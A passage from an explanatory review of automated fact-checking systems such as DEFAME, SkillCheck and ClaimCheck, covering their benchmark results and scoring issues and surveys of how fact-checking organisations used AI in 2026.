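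The Polish fact-checker wanted a reason for a tool's uncertainty, for example that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. A bare percentage would make him "more sceptical, not less". Seven of the ten interviewees also wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its makers had trained it on, so they could judge where it was likely to fail. Few AI companies publish this in detail.

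Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped members of the public spot false information but did not help journalists. A fluent explanation probably adds little for someone who intends to open the sources anyway.

### Grade

A system can organise the evidence and propose a verdict if a person checks the result. It can group sources that share an origin, set conflicting figures side by side and quote the passage behind each step of its reasoning. The person can then read a few passages to see whether the conclusion follows, which is much quicker than assembling the argument themselves.

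When the system returns "not enough evidence", a person must decide the verdict, because checking that result means searching again, and systems sometimes return it even when they have already retrieved the decisive passage. A person must also choose between neighbouring ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false", and settle what an ambiguous claim means. Professional organisations disagree most on these judgments, and the organisation that publishes the verdict has to defend it.

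## How well complete automated systems imitate the whole procedure

Most of the systems in earlier sections did one part of a fact-checker's job, such as tracing a photograph or reading a chart. A complete system starts with a claim and ends with a verdict and a written report, so a mistake in one step can spoil the steps after it. If a system takes four steps, gets each right 90% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will get all four right for only about 66% of claims (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Designers therefore let their systems go back and search again.

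### How DEFAME checks a claim

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that several later systems have borrowed. It combines a language model that accepts text and pictures, a set of search tools, and a report that grows as the check proceeds. The model uses the report as its memory, rereading it at every step.

The model first reads the claim and lists actions that might supply the missing information, choosing among a web search, an image search by description, a reverse image search and a geolocation tool. The software keeps a list of past actions so that the model doesn't repeat them.

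The software then carries out the plan. Each search returns at most three pages, and the software downloads their text and pictures. The geolocation tool only estimates which countries a picture might come from. The model writes a summary of what each result adds into the report and discards results that add nothing.

Next, the model reasons through the claim step by step, marks any gaps in the evidence and picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system returns to planning. It runs at most three rounds, then adds a short justification with links.

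One test claim was a picture captioned as showing Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after being shot. The shooting took place in May 2024, after the training data of GPT-4o, the model in the test, ended in October 2023. Using only its training data, GPT-4o called the claim false because it had no evidence for it. As part of DEFAME, the same model found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and called the claim true. The geolocation tool had wrongly suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave the news reports more weight.

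DEFAME's procedure resembles PolitiFact's checklist without the steps that involve other people, since it can't write to the claimant or phone an expert. Braun and colleagues blocked the major fact-checking websites so that the system couldn't copy a finished verdict.

Using GPT-4o, DEFAME gave the right verdict for 70.5% of the 500 claims in the AVeriTeC development set. GPT-4o alone scored 62.1%, which is only slightly better than always answering "refuted". That would score 61%, because 305 of the claims are false.

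Braun and colleagues also collected 300 claims from fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. On these claims, GPT-4o alone scored 35.2%, below the 43% it would have scored by answering "refuted" every time. DEFAME scored 69.7%, so nearly all of its value on recent claims came from the evidence it found.

### Which parts of DEFAME matter

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the effect on the 300 recent claims and on VERITE, a set of 1,001 pictures with true or false captions.

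| Version of DEFAME | Recent claims | Pictures with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.7% | 83.9% |
| No planning (runs each tool once) | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| No separate reasoning step | 67.0% | 83.8% |
| No geolocation | 65.7% | 80.6% |
| No reverse image search | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| No image search by description | 63.7% | 81.4% |
| One round only | 63.3% | 82.8% |
| No web search | 59.7% | 81.8% |

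Web search mattered most for the recent claims and reverse image search for the pictures, as a fact-checker would expect. Searching again after a failed attempt raised the score on the recent claims by about six points. Planning and the separate reasoning step had effects too small to be sure of, because the complete system's score on those claims varied by about 2.5 points between runs. But planning saved a lot of computing, since the model ran only the tools it needed.

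Braun and colleagues then read 119 cases that DEFAME had got wrong. The most common mistake was to confuse neighbouring verdicts such as "refuted" and "misleading". In other cases the system used all three rounds without finding the evidence, often because it was inside a video or behind a paid service. Sometimes it mixed up numbers or stopped too early, for example by accepting a claim as soon as it found a picture that matched the words, even if it wasn't the one in the post. In several cases DEFAME was right and the reference verdict was wrong.

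People also judged that reports from the complete system, DEFAME, justified their verdicts better than reports GPT-4o wrote by reasoning without any search. They gave 185 ratings to reports on 36 claims and found the two kinds equally logical. An editor therefore can't tell from the prose alone whether a model has looked anything up. Braun and colleagues, judging a 2024 model, wrote that their results "do not sufficiently warrant real-world application yet".

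### AFP's guidelines as instructions for an agent

DEFAME gives a model a fact-checker's tools but not a professional's instructions for using them. SkillCheck, which *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* introduced in October 2026, adds those instructions. Its developers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the procedures in two public AFP documents, a stylebook and a description of how the agency works, into a short instruction file and a set of reference files. They left out editorial policy and tasks that only people can do.

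Each reference file covers one task. The file on cross-checking, for example, explains how to decide whether sources are independent, how to compare them and what to do when they conflict. At each step, the model reads the instruction file and the list of reference files, then opens only those it needs. Giving it everything at once could make the relevant advice harder to find.

The table compares SkillCheck with plain DEFAME on 491 AVeriTeC claims. The last two columns give macro-F1, which weights the four possible verdicts equally.

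| Model | DEFAME, accuracy | SkillCheck, accuracy | DEFAME, macro-F1 | SkillCheck, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 70.8% | 74.8% | 43.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 69.4% | 74.2% | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 73.9% | 76.9% | 46.2 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) | 66.9% | 69.1% | 42.7 | 46.7 |

GPT-4o's four-point gain means about 20 more correct verdicts. Qwen's accuracy gain is small enough to be chance. The low scores in the last two columns suggest that all four models still did badly on the rarer verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking".

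Giving the models the original AFP documents raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini. Turning the documents into instructions added another 3.6 points for each, probably because the originals mix broad principles with procedures meant for people.

Most of the improvement came from better searching. Guidance during evidence retrieval alone gave GPT-4o three of its four points of improvement and GPT-4o mini three of its 4.8. The rest came from guidance on weighing the evidence.

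One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had told her Supreme Court confirmation hearing she needed no notes because she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. DEFAME accepted the claim after finding that she had held up a blank notepad. SkillCheck assessed the notepad and the quotation separately. It confirmed that she had used no notes, but found no primary source for the words and correctly rejected the claim.

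The same strictness could also lead to mistakes. To check a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas, DEFAME found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022, judged it close enough and correctly accepted the claim. SkillCheck looked for a 2020 statistic, found the 52% figure only in Buhari's speech of 1 October 2020, and answered "not enough information". A careful fact-checker would also not accept a president's speech as proof of a statistic, but would probably have found the official series.

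Better instructions also cost more to run. With GPT-4o, DEFAME used about 3,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models read) per claim and SkillCheck used about 26,000, and the model's cost rose from about 1 cent to 7 cents. With GPT-4o mini, SkillCheck cost less than half a cent per claim and was still more accurate than DEFAME with GPT-4o. Checking a claim took under a minute in either case.

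Every AVeriTeC claim in this test came with a fixed collection of web pages that included the evidence annotators had used. A search of the open web may not turn up the evidence needed. On 199 recent claims that required live searching, SkillCheck raised GPT-4o's score from 54.5% to 60.1% and Qwen3.5's from 56.4% to 62.9%.

Even with SkillCheck's help, these scores are well below the 69.7% that Braun and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on the full set of 300. Stricter handling of dates may explain part of the difference. When a claim had no recorded date, Braun and colleagues used the date of the fact-check, which let in anything published between the claim and the fact-check. SkillCheck's developers dropped those claims. The two sets of claims also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dates contributed.

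### Retrieved evidence and gold evidence

To test judging separately from searching, researchers sometimes give a model the gold evidence, which is the evidence that human annotators attached to a claim. According to *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, earlier agents that searched for themselves gave the right verdict for 54.2% to 72.8% of claims, while models with gold evidence scored over 81.6%. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly measured a drop of 17 to 29 points when their system had to search full collections.

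Newer systems have narrowed the gap. SkillCheck reached 76.9%, and Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) reported 76.4% for *ClaimCheck*, which uses live web search and Qwen3-4B, a small model that runs on a home graphics card. ClaimCheck follows much the same steps as DEFAME and took 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre chip and 79 seconds on the home card. A model eight times larger did no better on a sample of 100 claims. Turning off the model's written reasoning cut accuracy on a 100-claim sample from 75% to 54%.

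Putta and colleagues limited the evidence to pages that predated each claim. They also tested GPT-4o with OpenAI's web search, which they couldn't restrict by date. It scored 74.6%, partly because it often retrieved the fact-check that had supplied the reference verdict.

Gold evidence is also unusually helpful because the annotators had read the finished fact-check before they chose it, so their selection reflects some of the fact-checker's reasoning. A model that receives four questions and answers has much less to work out than one that must find the same four facts among 30 pages. The remaining errors, on nearly a fifth of claims, show that judging the evidence is still a problem, though a smaller one than finding it.

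Some of those errors probably reflect disagreement among annotators rather than mistakes by the models. The two groups of annotators who tested AVeriTeC's verdicts agreed on roughly 70% to 80% of the claims (a kappa of 0.62), depending on how one allows for chance. A system that scores 77% may therefore match the reference verdicts about as often as another group of people would. Further gains on this benchmark would be weak evidence that a system checks facts better.

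### The AVerImaTeC competition

The AVerImaTeC competition of February 2026 scored evidence as well as verdicts. Cao and colleagues gave teams 352 test claims that combined words with pictures. Teams could search a supplied collection of web pages and images, as well as the web. For each claim, a system had to submit a verdict, a justification and up to ten pieces of evidence.

A verdict received credit only if it was correct and the system had matched at least 30% of the annotators' evidence. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from 2025, judged the matches. If a piece of evidence included a picture, the model also rated how similar the system's picture was to the annotators' picture, from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancelled the match.

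This rule can give zero to a sound answer. Suppose a post claims that a picture of a flooded street shows Porto in 2025. The annotators have recorded four pieces of evidence: the picture was online in 2019, its photographer took it in Genoa, a shop in the background is in Genoa, and Porto had no flood that week. A system finds the 2019 copy and answers "refuted". The old copy alone proves that verdict, but the system has matched only one of the four pieces, or 25%, so it scores zero. If the annotators had recorded only three pieces, the same answer would have matched 33% and earned full credit.

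The table shows the results. The last column converts each team's official score into a number of claims.

| Team | Main model | Annotators' evidence matched | Official score | Claims credited, out of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.5455 | 192 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 0.5369 | 189 |
| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0.3466 | 122 |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 27% | 0.2557 | 90 |
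| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 0.2358 | 83 |
| fv | not reported | 16% | 0.1591 | 56 |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.1136 | 40 |

The two leading teams were only three claims apart. HUMANE won with Gemini 2.5 Pro against systems that used the newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Many entries in the supplied collection were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so HUMANE fetched the pages again with an automated browser. This added 24% more text about the claims' words and 16% more about their pictures. Nobody measured how much this contributed to the win, but DEFAME had failed on pages it couldn't open.

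The presentation of evidence affected the score too. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes the third-placed system, which makes one request to GPT-5.1 per claim at an average cost of 1.3 cents. On 152 development claims, it scored 0.31 when it submitted only its answers to the questions it had generated. The score rose to 0.39 when the developers joined each question to its answer and attached the matching picture, though an editor would have learned much the same facts from both versions.

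All the systems did badly when the right verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". HUMANE earned no credit on the 21 test claims with insufficient evidence. The baseline, which came last overall, did best on these, getting about four right. Only HUMANE earned any credit on the seven claims with conflicting evidence, getting two right. These numbers are too small to rank the teams, but they fit other research, cited by Cao and colleagues, that found models reason poorly when their sources conflict. The scoring rule may also contribute, because if the annotators' evidence consists partly of questions nobody could answer, a system can find little that matches it by searching.

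For most fact-checkers, this weakness matters more than the low scores on false claims. If a system can flag the claims it can't settle, a person can check those, but if it always returns a firm verdict, a person has to check everything. Developers in the competition have little reason to fix the problem, because 78% of the test claims were false and only 8% fell into the two difficult categories. Ullrich and Drchal warn that this imbalance makes the score a poor measure for systems in ordinary use.

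Automatic scoring of evidence is unreliable. Members of five teams rated samples of the submitted evidence by hand, with two teams rating each sample. Cao and colleagues measured how similarly the judges ranked the samples, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The human judges agreed with one another at about 0.5 on how fully the evidence covered the annotators' version, while the automatic scores agreed with the human ones at only 0.31.

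For HUMANE's submissions, agreement between the automatic and human scores was 0.06, close to none. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the annotators' evidence included the picture from the claim. The human judges often thought repeating that picture was unnecessary, but the scoring model counted its absence as a mismatch. The judges still ranked the teams in broadly the same order as the official ranking, so the automatic score is adequate for ranking systems but weak evidence about any single answer.

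### Tests of newer models

The best-known results for complete systems used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of December 2026. The newest models in the SkillCheck tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are open-weight models that are behind the strongest commercial ones. A system like SkillCheck would probably do better with one of the strongest commercial models, but it is hard to predict how much better. ClaimCheck scored the same with a small model as with a larger one, and its accuracy fell to 67% when the developers switched to OpenAI's o4-mini without rewriting the instructions they had tuned for Qwen.

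Old benchmarks can't reliably show how well automated systems imitate the whole procedure, because recent models may have seen the original fact-checks in training. Even the 300 claims that Braun and colleagues collected to avoid this problem end in January 2025, so newer models may have seen those fact-checks too. In the AVerImaTeC competition, most teams scored higher on the 22 claims that were newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data than on the other 330. HUMANE earned credit for 16 of the 22. These results suggest that the leading scores did not come from memorized fact-checks, although 22 claims is a very small sample.

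Tests that use fresh claims, such as the VeriTaS benchmark, are more informative. No model tested on VeriTaS claims from early 2026 reached an acceptable error. Caulfield's agent dates from November 2026, but only Caulfield judged its results.

### How organisations use AI in 2026

Fact-checkers have adopted AI faster than they have adopted complete systems. In February 2026, IFCN surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of its members, for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 53.3% used AI tools routinely and another 27.7% had tested some. Only 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier.

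The most common use of AI was research and gathering information (77.4% of organisations), followed by translation (55.5%), producing images, video or audio (37.2%), and writing and editing (30.7%). The 77.4% presumably includes organisations that were only trying AI out, since it is higher than the share that had built AI into their routine. It also covers everything from asking a chatbot for background to running an agent, so it doesn't measure how many organisations let software collect the evidence for a whole check.

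Some organisations have built their own tools, mostly to find claims at the start of the process and to inform the audience at the end. According to an IFCN newsletter, Full Fact's software reads headlines, transcribes broadcasts and scans social media for claims worth checking, and the organisation offered it to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections. *AI and the Future of News 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) summarises a March conference where Full Fact and the Spanish organisation Maldita described language models that find and classify claims among millions of sentences. A newer version ranks the claims by how much harm they could do. Aos Fatos in Brazil runs Fátima, a chatbot that answers readers' questions, and is developing Busca Fatos, a tool that gives context during live events.

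These tools help organisations decide what to check or share what they already know. With most of them, people still do the work between those two steps, which DEFAME and SkillCheck try to automate.

### What fact-checkers refuse to delegate

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Their use of AI ranged from asking a chatbot occasional questions to in-house systems and public chatbots. The interviewees saw language models as assistants in a process that people lead, and limited automation to protect the principles of their work. They complained of invented information, sources they couldn't trace and uneven quality across languages.

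*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), a second paper from the same interviews, covers AI on social media. Since 2025, X has let language models draft Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post when users who usually disagree rate them helpful. Many of the fact-checkers said AI shouldn't publish such notes without human oversight, but they were happy for it to draft notes, summarise other people's contributions and find earlier fact-checks. One interviewee worried about tools "programmed sort of in one part of the world" misreading claims from elsewhere.

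Fact-checkers therefore mostly refuse to let AI publish or decide, and object less to using it for searching. European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-Checking* (2026), which summarises a panel of researchers, likewise says that fact-checkers use AI for efficiency but don't let it make journalistic decisions. It also says that the limits are already clearly defined, but the IFCN survey supports this only in part. In the survey, 50.4% of organisations had formal guidelines on AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and another 27% were writing them. Public chatbots are an exception to the general rule, because they normally reply before an editor could read the answer.

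Fact-checkers' expectations of AI have become more cautious as their use of it has grown. In the IFCN survey, 73% of organisations expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years. The share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. The most common obstacles were ethical or editorial concerns (54%), high costs (48.9%) and a lack of reliable tools (44.5%). Running a model is probably not the main expense, since the research systems cost a few cents per claim. Adapting and maintaining the software takes staff, and 38.3% of the organisations had cut full-time employees in 2025.

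These answers come from the people who choose the tools, and the interviews took place before February 2026, so they may not reflect the newest agents. They also don't measure how much time the tools save or how many errors reach readers. A model that checks a claim in a minute saves far less than the days a fact-checker might otherwise spend, because somebody still has to examine the result.

The time a system saves depends partly on how long a person takes to examine its answers. Suppose a full check takes four hours, and one in four of the system's answers is unusable, so that a person has to start again. If examining each answer takes 30 minutes, the average claim takes 90 minutes (30 plus a quarter of 240), which saves more than half the time. If examining an answer takes three hours, because the system doesn't show its sources and the person has to search again, the average is four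 hours and the system saves no time.

The calculation assumes that the person notices every bad answer. In practice some errors will get through, and this is most likely when the verdict is plausible and the report is well written. A trial of the time saved would therefore also have to count the mistakes in the published articles, and compare both figures with those for the same organisation working without the system.
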